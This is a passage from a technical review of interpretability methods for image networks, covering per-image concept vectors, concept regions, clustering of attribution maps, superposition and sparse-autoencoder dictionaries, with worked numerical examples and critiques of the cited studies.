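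Cutting the tree for "car" gave three groups in both detectors: near, mid-distance, and distant cars. The researchers call such groups sub-concepts. In the four classifiers, they found only the near and mid-distance groups. They suggest this is because ImageNet photographs usually show one large object and the classifiers' deeper layers have coarse grids.

The split is plausible, since a near car shows wheels and windows while a distant one may be only a few positions wide. But the researchers set the height of the cut by hand, so the method didn't determine the number of groups. Vectors that change continuously with distance could also be cut into three groups. Fitting the Gaussian mixtures sets the number of clouds automatically, and many concepts got more than one. However, UMAP distorts distances, so some of the gaps between clouds may come from the projection.

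The vectors also help to find unusual images. For each vector, Mikriukov and colleagues add up its distances to all the other vectors of the same concept, then look at the images with the largest totals. These included a capybara whose mask was only an outline, a photograph showing just a person's hand, and animals pictured with others that made the image confusing. The method looks useful for finding bad labels, but the researchers leave open whether the networks also make more mistakes on these unusual images.

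### Where car, bus and truck overlap

Two concepts can also have overlapping sets of vectors. Mikriukov and colleagues measured this overlap by clustering the vectors of all the concepts together and calculating purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For example, if one cluster has eight car vectors and two truck vectors, and another has six truck vectors and four bus vectors, the purity is (8 + 6)/20 = 0.7.

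In EfficientNet, purity rose from 0.27 in the middle layer tested to 0.47 in the last. MobileNetV3 reached only 0.30, and YOLOv5 peaked at 0.43 before its last layer. SWIN, a transformer, had the highest purity, 0.61. These figures may somewhat overstate how much the concepts mix, because the clustering rule stops splitting a mixed group once it holds less than 5% of the vectors, which is about one concept's share if all 19 are equally common. Such a group can still contain smaller, purer groups.

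Retrieval measures how well concepts separate without requiring a choice of clusters. For each vector, the researchers found the nearest vectors from other images and scored how many of them, weighted by rank, belonged to the same concept. A score of 1 would mean that every neighbour matched. With the five nearest neighbours, the score in EfficientNet rose from 0.34 in the middle layer to 0.61 in the last, so concepts separate more with depth, but far from completely.

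Cars, buses and trucks had some of the most entangled vectors in every network. One of the measures behind this finding is

separation = (smallest distance to another concept's vector) / (average distance within the concept)

In EfficientNet's last layer, separation was 0.05 for trucks, 0.06 for cars and 0.15 for buses, compared with 0.78 for zebras. But the numerator of separation depends on a single pair of vectors. If one vehicle in the dataset is labeled both "car" and "truck", with nearly the same mask for each, its two vectors almost coincide, and separation falls close to zero for both concepts however far apart the other vectors are.

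Mikriukov and colleagues found such double labels in the mixed clusters. They also found that "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, so some trucks look like cars. A labelling error reveals little about the network, but a van that lands among the cars may show that the network's categories differ from the dataset's.

A second measure counts the vectors that are closer to a vector of another concept than to any other vector of their own concept. One image labeled with two concepts affects this measure much less than the first. Cars again overlapped most with trucks, though the researchers attribute this partly to the large number of cars, which makes it more likely that one will be close to any given truck.

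### Using one image's vector on another image

Mikriukov and colleagues don't expect a vector fitted to one image to work well on others. To see why, suppose a layer has three channels, for fur, sofa fabric and dog snouts, and a cat produces the vector (3, 0, 0) in two photographs. In the first, the cat lies on a fluffy sofa, which produces (1, 3, 0). In the second, it sits beside a dog, which produces (3, 0, 3).

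The weights (1, −2, 0) work in the first photograph, giving 3 for the cat and 1 − 6 = −5 for the sofa. The weights (1, 0, −3) work in the second, giving 3 for the cat and 3 − 9 = −6 for the dog. The two directions are 82 degrees apart, although the cat's activations are identical in both photographs. If we swap them, both backgrounds end up inside the mask, because the first direction gives 3 for the dog, the same as for the cat, and the second gives 1 for the sofa.

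The average of the two, (1, −1, −1.5), handles both photographs correctly, giving 3 for the cat, −2 for the sofa and −1.5 for the dog. This is the idea behind using a cluster's mean as a vector for new images. Averaging helps less when two kinds of instance need conflicting weights, as near and distant cars might.

The paper reports no scores for one image's vector on other images, so it doesn't measure this failure directly. It does compare the vectors' scores on their own images with the scores of several shared vectors. The table gives the average IoU on MS COCO for the last layer tested in each convolutional network.

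| Vector | YOLOv5 | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the same image | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Best-matching cluster mean | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Net2Vec, one vector per concept | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Mean of all single-image vectors | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Network Dissection, one channel | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The fourth row gives an indirect idea of how well single vectors transfer. The reading from a mean vector is the mean of the readings from all the individual vectors:

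v̄ · a = (1/n) · Σ_i (v_i · a)

The mean vector therefore works like a vote among all the single-image detectors. Such a vote usually does better than a typical detector alone, so a typical single vector would probably score below 0.36 to 0.47 on other images. This inference would be easy to test by applying every vector to every other image of its concept, which needs no new fitting. The results would also show whether vectors from near cars fail mainly on distant ones.

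The gap between an image's own vector and Net2Vec's shared one depends strongly on the layer. In EfficientNet, it shrinks from 0.25 in the middle layer to 0.11 in the next layer tested and 0.01 in the last. This could mean the network brings the different kinds of instance together in its deeper layers.

The gap is small partly because the single-image fits in EfficientNet's last layer were evidently poor. For animals in that layer, Net2Vec's shared vector scored 0.64 and the images' own vectors only 0.58. A vector fitted well to one image should rarely score lower on that image than a shared vector, since the fitting could have arrived at the same weights. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that one vector is enough.

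The comparison also favors the cluster means, because their scores come from the best-matching of several means, while Net2Vec has only one vector per concept. Finding the best match requires a mask, so someone segmenting a new photograph without one would have to choose a mean another way. Even with this advantage, the cluster means scored 0.05 to 0.10 lower than Net2Vec in the last layer of all three transformers. Cluster means are a good way to examine sub-concepts, but the results don't establish that they segment better than a global vector.

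### Why a shared vector can lose a small group

Mikriukov and colleagues estimate that a global vector starts to hide small groups at only 50 to 100 images. They support this with a calculation about sampling rather than an experiment.

Suppose 10 out of 100 photographs show a particular sub-concept, and someone fits a vector to each of several random samples of ten photographs. The chance that all ten photographs in a given sample show the sub-concept is about 6 in 100 trillion, and the chance that at least seven do is less than one in a million. Refitting a global vector to random subsets will therefore almost never isolate the sub-concept.

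We can't tell from this how badly a vector fitted to all 100 photographs would do on those ten. It could do quite badly, because Net2Vec's training objective adds up errors over pixels. If 90 near cars each fill 30% of their photographs and 10 distant cars each fill 1%, the distant cars make up only about 0.4% of all the car pixels, so missing every one of them would hardly affect the objective. Fitting a separate vector to each photograph gives every distant car its own vector, however small the car is.

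The number of images needed to hide a sub-concept must depend on how common it is, how large its instances are, and how much its best weights differ from those of other sub-concepts. The figure of 50 to 100 is a plausible guess. Fitting global vectors to increasingly large sets of images, and scoring them separately on near and distant cars, would give a better estimate.

### Too few positions and too much background

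A vector fitted to one photograph has the same weakness as groups fitted to one photograph, because a layer like mixed4d has 528 channels but only 196 positions. Resizing to 100×100 gives 10,000 pixels, but each is a blend of the same 196 values. If the 196 activation vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights can reproduce any pattern on the grid, including a random one. A high IoU on the image used for fitting is therefore poor evidence that the layer represents the concept.

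Mikriukov and colleagues reply that a linear model is too simple to overfit the positions of one image. This is unconvincing when the model has more weights than the image has positions, though the similar activations of neighbouring positions limit the overfitting. Fitting vectors to randomly placed masks would show how much of the IoU comes from overfitting.

Their retrieval results are better evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. Each image's vector is fitted separately, so if the weights were arbitrary, the nearest neighbours wouldn't belong to the same concept as often as they do. The researchers also added noise to the images and refitted the vectors. In the convolutional networks, the new vectors had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with the originals when the noise was 1% of the pixel range, and 0.58 to 0.71 when it was 10%. They call the vectors robust even at 10%, which is generous,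 since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variance.

But even stable vectors could describe the scene as much as the object. A vector fitted to a cat beside a monitor mostly retrieved other cats near monitors or laptops. The vectors for "person" formed smaller groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. These groups may reflect the people's poses and clothes, or the courts, snow and water around them. The same doubt applies to the cars, since distant cars tend to appear in wide street scenes.

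Mikriukov and colleagues accept that the background affects the vectors and see this as an advantage. Someone debugging a network may want to know how it separates a cat specifically from a sofa, which a global vector doesn't show. The researchers also argue that separate vectors can expose a network's reliance on backgrounds. This is a good argument for using the vectors in retrieval, but it doesn't justify treating every group as a sub-concept, because the same kind of object can produce different vectors against different backgrounds.

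*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) explains that Net2Vec's vector is used to separate any instance of a concept from any background, while a single-image vector separates the instances in one photograph from that photograph's background. The spread of the single-image vectors therefore reflects variation in both the objects and their surroundings.

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting each object onto many random backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the resulting images. This would remove much of the original scene's influence but make the pictures less realistic. If near and distant cars still formed separate groups, the case for calling them sub-concepts would be much stronger. Another problem is that one photograph can contain both a near and a distant car, whose features then mix in a single vector. Separate masks for each car would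 help, but they require more labelling, and it would still be unclear how to treat the other cars in the background.

### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, also allow a concept to have several clusters, but they pool the examples from the start. Their motivating case is the concept "striped" in a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the four animals sit at the corners of a square:

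tigers (1, 1), zebras (−1, −1), lions (1, −1), cows (−1, 1)

The network can easily tell the four classes apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. A linear classifier gives the reading w · h + b. Tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, so their readings add up to 2b, as do the readings for lions and cows. The classifier would need b > 0 to make the first two readings positive and b < 0 to make the other two negative, so no concept vector can separate the two groups.

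Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a measure of how close an activation vector h is to examples with and without the concept:

ρ(h) = (average similarity to examples with it) − (average similarity to examples without it)

Similarity decreases with distance, so ρ is positive near the tigers or the zebras and negative near the lions or the cows. The concept's region is the part of the space where the tigers and zebras dominate, and it can consist of separate pieces. In practice, a support vector classifier finds the boundary, keeping only the examples it needs.

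They fitted each region to 200 images with the concept and 200 without it. In tests on new images of handwritten digits and birds, the regions identified concepts more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in deeper layers. This fits the idea that concepts occupy several clusters. But a more flexible classifier can find combinations that the network never uses, so better accuracy alone doesn't show how the network represents a concept.

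They also compared TCAV's score with a region-based score, which is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. For the bird classifier, a fine-tuned Inception V3, the region-based score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of each species' photographs that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. For the digits, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.60.

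This comparison favours regions by design, because their score estimates how often a concept appears in a class, which is also what the human labels measure. TCAV estimates whether more of the concept would raise the class score. A network could detect a yellow wing reliably but ignore it when naming the species, and the region and TCAV scores should then differ.

Each concept has its own region, and Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a way to measure how much two regions overlap. Mikriukov and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that sharp regions can't represent the overlap between concepts such as "car" and "truck". However, a region doesn't show which of its examples belong together. It could contain both near and distant cars, with no indication that they form two groups.

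### Clustering explanations of single images

The same approach of explaining each image separately and then looking for groups also works with attribution maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call their version SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis. It doesn't need concept labels:

1. Compute an attribution map for each image of a class.
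2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which treats the maps as a network of points linked by similarity.
4. Use a large gap between successive eigenvalues of that network as a sign of well-separated groups, and inspect those groups.

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' relevance therefore adds up to the original score.

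The main convolutional example is a network fine-tuned to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC. SpRAy found several distinct groups of maps for "aeroplane". In one, the relevance lay on the padding added at the edges to make the photographs square. Aeroplanes usually appear against a plain blue sky, so their padding tended to be plain blue. The researchers had already looked through individual maps for all 20 classes and missed this. Changing how the padding was made strongly changed the network's output, which confirms that the padding mattered.

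In a better-known result from the same paper, an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors answered "horse" because of a source tag in the corner of photographs. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

SpRAy shows why the number of examples matters even when each explanation covers only one image. A single strange map may look like an accident, but it is much harder to dismiss when it belongs to a group of dozens of similar maps. The maps only show where the relevance is, though. Two photographs can have relevance in the same place for different reasons, and an object can produce maps that look unrelated when it appears on the left of one image and the right of another. The method works well for padding and corner tags because they appear in fixed places.

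*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by using t-SNE or UMAP to plot the coordinates that spectral clustering produces, so that people can look for groups by eye in larger datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. SpRAy separated the images into two clusters, which the study interprets as classification by colour and by shape. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the digits are centred and the experimenters added the colour themselves.

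## Dictionaries shared across many images

Fitting a separate direction to each photograph gives a thousand directions for a thousand photographs. A dictionary instead uses one set of directions for many images, so describing a new image only requires finding how much of each direction to use.

### One factorisation for a whole class

The simplest dictionaries extend the per-image factorisation in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang and colleagues stack the activation matrices of many images of a class and factorise them together, again as A ≈ S · G. For 300 photographs in mixed4d, the stacked matrix A would have 300 · 196 = 58,800 rows and 528 columns. All 300 photographs share the directions in the rows of G. S has a row for every position in every photograph, so the amounts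 still belong to individual images. For a new photograph, G stays the same. The amounts s at a position with the activation vector a are the non-negative numbers that minimise

‖a − s · G‖²

*CRAFT*, by Fel and colleagues, treats new images this way, after fitting the directions to crops from images of one class.

In the earlier three-channel example, the groups (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) from one photograph left 23% of the vector (2, 0, 3) in a second photograph unexplained. Factorising both photographs together into three groups could add (2, 0, 3) as the third group. Another photograph with the vector (4, 1, 3) would then need no new fitting, because its vector is exactly (2, 1, 0) + (2, 0, 3).

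The explanations are invertible in that multiplying the amounts by G gives back approximate activations. The remaining layers can process these, and any change in the network's answer shows how much the approximation lost.

Directions fitted to images of Labradors may describe images of trucks badly, though. If the layer represents hundreds of features, a factorisation with a few dozen directions also has to merge some of them. If the layer represents more features than it has channels, as the superposition hypothesis claims, the dictionary needs more directions than there are channels.

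### Three features in two channels

Two channels can carry three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each vector has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. As before, a feature's reading is the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

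| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. When two features are active, each reads 0.5, the same reading as if both were present at half strength. Three active features cancel out completely.

This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is active in 5% of cases, independently of the others. Giving two features a channel each and dropping the third causes a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or 0.05 on average. Superposition causes a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, but these cases are rare, so the average is about 0.004. If each feature were active half the time, the average would be 0.5 without superposition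 and 0.56 with it, so dropping a feature would be slightly better.

Features in a convolutional network can share channels more easily when they rarely occur at the same position. Car windows and dog snouts seldom do, which may be why InceptionV1 can spread its car feature over channels that mostly respond to dogs.

The example lets channels take negative values, which they can't do after a layer's ReLU. If every feature only adds to the channels, no two directions can be more than 90 degrees apart, and the false readings are positive. A detector can still remove small false readings by subtracting a constant. Subtracting 0.2, for example, reduces a false reading of 0.2 to 0 and a true reading of 1 to 0.8.

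### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

The superposition example started with known directions, but in a real network researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract features from a small language model. The procedure for a convolutional layer is as follows.

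1. Run many images through the network and record the activation vectors x at some of their positions.
2. Compute the amount of each feature with the encoder: f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e).
3. Rebuild the vector with the decoder: x̂ = b_d + f_1 · d_1 + f_2 · d_2 + …
4. Adjust W_e, b_e, b_d and the directions d_i to reduce the loss, averaged over all the vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i · ‖d_i‖

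The first term of the loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x. The second penalises the total feature activation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Including the length of d_i in the penalty prevents the autoencoder from lowering it by halving f_i and doubling d_i.

A dictionary with more directions than channels can rebuild the same vector in many ways, and the penalty determines which one training favors. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the amounts (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the vector (1, 0). Their penalties are λ and 4λ, so training favors the first, which uses a single feature.

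The penalty on the amounts causes some reconstruction error even when an exact reconstruction is possible. If a direction of length 1 could rebuild a vector exactly with an amount of 1, the loss at amount f is (1 − f)² + λ · f, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the amount is 0.9, so the rebuilt vector is 10% too short.

The encoder adds to the error because it computes each amount in one step. The amounts (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the vector for features 1 and 2 exactly, but no set of encoder weights gives the correct amounts for both single features and pairs. Factorisation avoids this by solving for the amounts in each new image, which takes longer.

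### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, up to mixed3b. Gorton took vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions show background and produce weak ones. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as its layer had channels.

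Earlier researchers had found channels in mixed3b that respond to curves, each preferring its own orientation, with gaps between some of the preferred orientations. Gorton tested the dictionary's directions on synthetic curves with many orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known channels, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

This is good evidence for the new detectors, because synthetic curves vary in orientation and radius without the other variation found in photographs. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and each direction's highest activation, not just those that activated it most.

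Another channel in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected the combined direction was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the combined direction's highest activation fell, while those of the other two rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

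Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. The examples show that a dictionary can find interpretable directions missing from the channels, but not what fraction of the dictionary's directions are interpretable.

*Group crosscoders* extend the method to families of features such as these curves. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), the encoder receives the mixed3b activations for an original image, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the activations for 32 rotated and reflected versions of it. Each feature therefore has one amount and 32 directions. For a curve detector, these directions should show how the layer represents the same curve at other angles.

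### Features that cross branches

To save computing, Gorton had trained the mixed3b dictionary on only the 5×5 branch of the module's parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. A dictionary for the whole layer showed that this expectation was often wrong. The most specialised direction had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many directions seemed to spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most specialised, so the mistake matters less for them than for other features.

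In a preliminary test on mixed5b, the last Inception module, Gorton found that a small fraction of directions were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch and most were more spread out. A dictionary fitted to one branch would therefore miss part of most features there.

In a separate post on mixed5b, Gorton reports interpretable features recovered from polysemantic channels and a circuit connecting features in mixed5a and mixed5b (cited in Bozoukov, 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*). These results suggest the method isn't limited to simple features such as curves, but the post is a preliminary exploration.

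Bozoukov studied the layers between these, mixed4a to mixed4e, with dictionaries that covered every branch. These autoencoders keep the 32 largest amounts at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. The mixed4d dictionary has 16 directions per channel, or 8,448 in total.

In mixed4d, directions for parts of animals had a share of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the 5×5 branch. Bozoukov treats this as specialisation, but its strength depends on how the share is computed. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, so an evenly spread direction would have a share of about 0.12 if the share is a sum of weights, but √(64/528), or about 0.35, if it is a ratio of vector lengths. Bozoukov describes it as a share of the norm, which suggests a ratio of vector lengths and therefore much weaker specialisation. Either way, the other branches carry a substantial part of these features.

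He also traced a circuit from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through a more general animal feature in mixed4c, to features for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. To find each link, he removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature and looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most. Such a link may rest on very few vectors, even though each dictionary was fitted to about a billion.

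### Feature synergy

If features are spread over several channels, combining channels should sometimes give a clearer feature than any single channel does. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 channels over all positions and called each average a neuron.

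The interpretability index is the average similarity, as measured by a separate image network, between the five images that most activate a neuron or direction. The same measure was used in place of people in an earlier experiment on predicting activations. It agreed with people moderately well in early layers, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Klindt and colleagues clustered the activation vectors with k-means and used the cluster centres as directions. These scored higher than the neurons and than directions from principal components, factorisation and a small sparse autoencoder. They also did better when the test images came from the middle of the activation range, so their advantage wasn't limited to the strongest examples.

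For two neurons a and b, they define synergy as

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index, and each neuron's activations are first put on a common scale. If the neurons score −0.020 and −0.022 and their sum scores −0.017, the synergy is 0.003. Most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction of them became more interpretable when added together. In one of the paper's examples, the images for the sum look much more alike than the images for either neuron.

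Superposition would predict synergy, but simpler explanations could also account for it. Two channels might carry the same feature with different noise, and adding them would average out some of it. The 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, and each score depends on only five images, so chance probably also inflates the highest synergies somewhat.

The k-means result has a similar problem. A group's centre is close to many similar activation vectors, so the images that activate it most will tend to look alike even if the layer has no superposition. When Klindt and colleagues ran the same comparison on untrained networks, the directions still beat the neurons. An untrained network hasn't learned any features to pack together, so the advantage alone isn't evidence that training produces superposition.

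Recordings from the visual cortex of macaques showed a similar pattern. In brain scans of people, the k-means directions also matched better than single units did, both between people and between sessions with the same person. This is an encouraging sign that the directions are general, though averaging over many noisy measurements would also make them more reproducible.

### Measuring superposition

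Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure superposition directly. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer and compute each feature's share p_i of the total activation over all the samples. The effective number of features F and the amount of superposition ψ are

F = e^H, where H = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i
ψ = F / N

and N is the number of channels. Three equally active features in two channels give F = 3 and ψ = 1.5. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, F is only about 1.9 and ψ is 0.95. The measure therefore counts features by how much the layer uses them, and a value below 1 doesn't rule out that some of them overlap.

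Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on small networks trained to compress 20 features into 5 neurons, a design that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The weights of such a network show how much its features overlap, so a reference value can be computed from them. The measure, computed from sparse autoencoders, had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

They then used it to test a prediction by Elhage and colleagues that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, should reduce superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in early layers but rose up to fourfold in deep ones, so the prediction did not hold in general. Narrow networks and networks trained on harder tasks were more likely to lose features.

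These results are much better evidence of how networks differ than of how many features each one has. F can't exceed the number of directions in the dictionary, so a dictionary four times as large as the layer can't give a ψ above 4. The measure also assumes that the autoencoder has found the network's features. If it splits one feature into several, the measured superposition goes up although the network hasn't changed. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than taking the counts literally.

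### Naming the directions

After a direction is fitted to millions of vectors, someone still has to name it by looking at images that activate it. If they look only at the top few, the label is based on a tiny sample and has all the weaknesses of extreme examples.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to recognise aircraft, then fitted a dictionary to its final stage. Sharma interpreted the directions from the image patches that activated them most, and several appeared to correspond to recognisable aircraft parts. Suppressing selected features changed the class scores, which shows that the network used them. But some directions were still polysemantic, and their locations in the image were coarse.

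In vision transformers, top images can fail to explain a feature for another reason. A transformer can carry information about one part of an image at a different position, so the patch with the strongest activation may not show what caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports both such non-localised features and the risk that top images may not explain them. Convolutional networks have a milder form of this problem because of their large receptive fields.

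Changing a feature and observing the output gives a second source of evidence. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) names features of vision transformers from example images, then tests those names by manipulating the features' directions. A name would fail this test if it fit the images but predicted the wrong effect on the output.

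In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) measured how well labels predict the activations of dictionary directions in three vision transformers. They divided each image into a 4×4 grid, and a captioning model described each patch. A language model used the descriptions and activations for five of a direction's top ten images to guess what the direction responds to. It then used that guess to predict the activations in the other five top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

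The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the network, the dataset and the type of autoencoder. In one test, shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the labels contained some information. But even the best dictionaries were much less predictable than a list of neatly named features would suggest. The score also didn't correlate strongly with another measure of interpretability, based on how similar a feature's images are, so a dictionary can score well on one and badly on the other.

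Some of the low scores may come from the labelling, because captions discard visual detail and many of the language model's explanations were generic. In a survey of 16 people, their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's, but the survey covered only two directions and the estimate was imprecise. The dictionaries may also have been poor. Each was built from a few thousand images, and the simplest type was barely sparse, with about half its features active at a time.

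*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more favourable results, with features that were valid and interpretable on evaluations its researchers developed. The choice of evaluation probably explains part of the difference, since there is so little agreement between measures.

Large dictionaries also make it easy to label features falsely. If a researcher tests 8,448 directions for a link with a concept that none of them represents, about 422 will pass at the usual 5% significance level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the label. The method selects a feature only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy.

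In a small language model, 129 of the 512 most active features passed this test for whether a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but that goes too far, because a feature for place names could be real and have nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked the film.

### A different seed or a different size

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If its directions are the network's own features, training with a different seed should give nearly the same directions. A common check, described in *Aligned Training* (2026), matches each direction in the first dictionary with the closest one in the second and averages the cosines between the pairs.

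Suppose the first dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Matching each direction in the first to its closest direction in the second gives cosines of 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9. But both match (1, 0), and (0, 1) has no close counterpart in the first dictionary. The average can therefore be high even when some features in one dictionary are missing from the other.

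*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that training with different seeds produces substantially different dictionaries. It also disputes a proposed solution, the archetypal autoencoder, which had appeared much more stable. In the comparisons that suggested this stability, both runs started from the same directions, so their final agreement didn't show that training had brought them together.

Other results, from language models, are less discouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found many stable features alongside the unstable ones in several models. Most of the stability disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Stability can therefore help to separate what a model has learned from what an autoencoder can find in almost any activations, a test that the k-means directions failed.

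Unstable directions can still be meaningful as a group. One dictionary might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No direction in one dictionary closely matches a direction in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. The pair may reliably capture something about the network even though neither direction should be labeled separately.

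The share of stable features depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. These dictionaries were trained on a billion tokens, the units that make up a transformer's input. Using a single run, the researchers could predict fairly well which features were stable, largely from how crowded each direction's neighbourhood was. If this also works for image networks, researchers could identify their stable features without training several dictionaries.

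A larger dictionary may also split a feature for dogs' ears into separate features for left and right ears. Both versions could be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. Bereska and colleagues varied dictionary size on an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the effective number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept rising if it was weak, which they attribute to arbitrary splitting.

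Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov compares dictionaries trained from different seeds, so it is unknown whether the InceptionV1 features are stable. The new curve detectors would probably reappear, since they fill gaps in a regular family. Checking the more complex features in later layers would require little more than training the same autoencoder again with a different seed.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

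A dictionary, like the groups from a single photograph, explains only the part of the activations that it can rebuild. In the vision transformers that Chiaburu and colleagues studied, the dictionaries accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance. Even at 93%, the typical error is about a quarter of the activations' typical distance from their average (√0.07 ≈ 0.26).

Accurate reconstruction also didn't guarantee interpretable features. Some dictionaries that reconstructed more than 95% of the variance had label scores below 0.1. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well using many directions that mean little individually, as randomly rotated axes do.

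The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct isn't always useful to the network. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for studying vision transformers, reports cases where replacing activations with their reconstruction slightly improved the model's performance. It also reports that good dictionaries for vision can need many more active features than those for language, so a short list of active features may leave out more in an image model than in a language model.

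The InceptionV1 papers don't report how much of the activations their dictionaries reconstruct. Their samples also overrepresent strong activations. Bozoukov used only the ten longest vectors from the 196 positions in each image, so training did little to make the dictionaries accurate for weakly activating backgrounds or weak instances of a feature.

A shared dictionary is also more likely to miss rare features, because leaving them out barely changes the average error, just as missing the distant cars would barely change Net2Vec's objective. Measuring each image's error separately and inspecting the images with the largest errors would reveal some of these failures.
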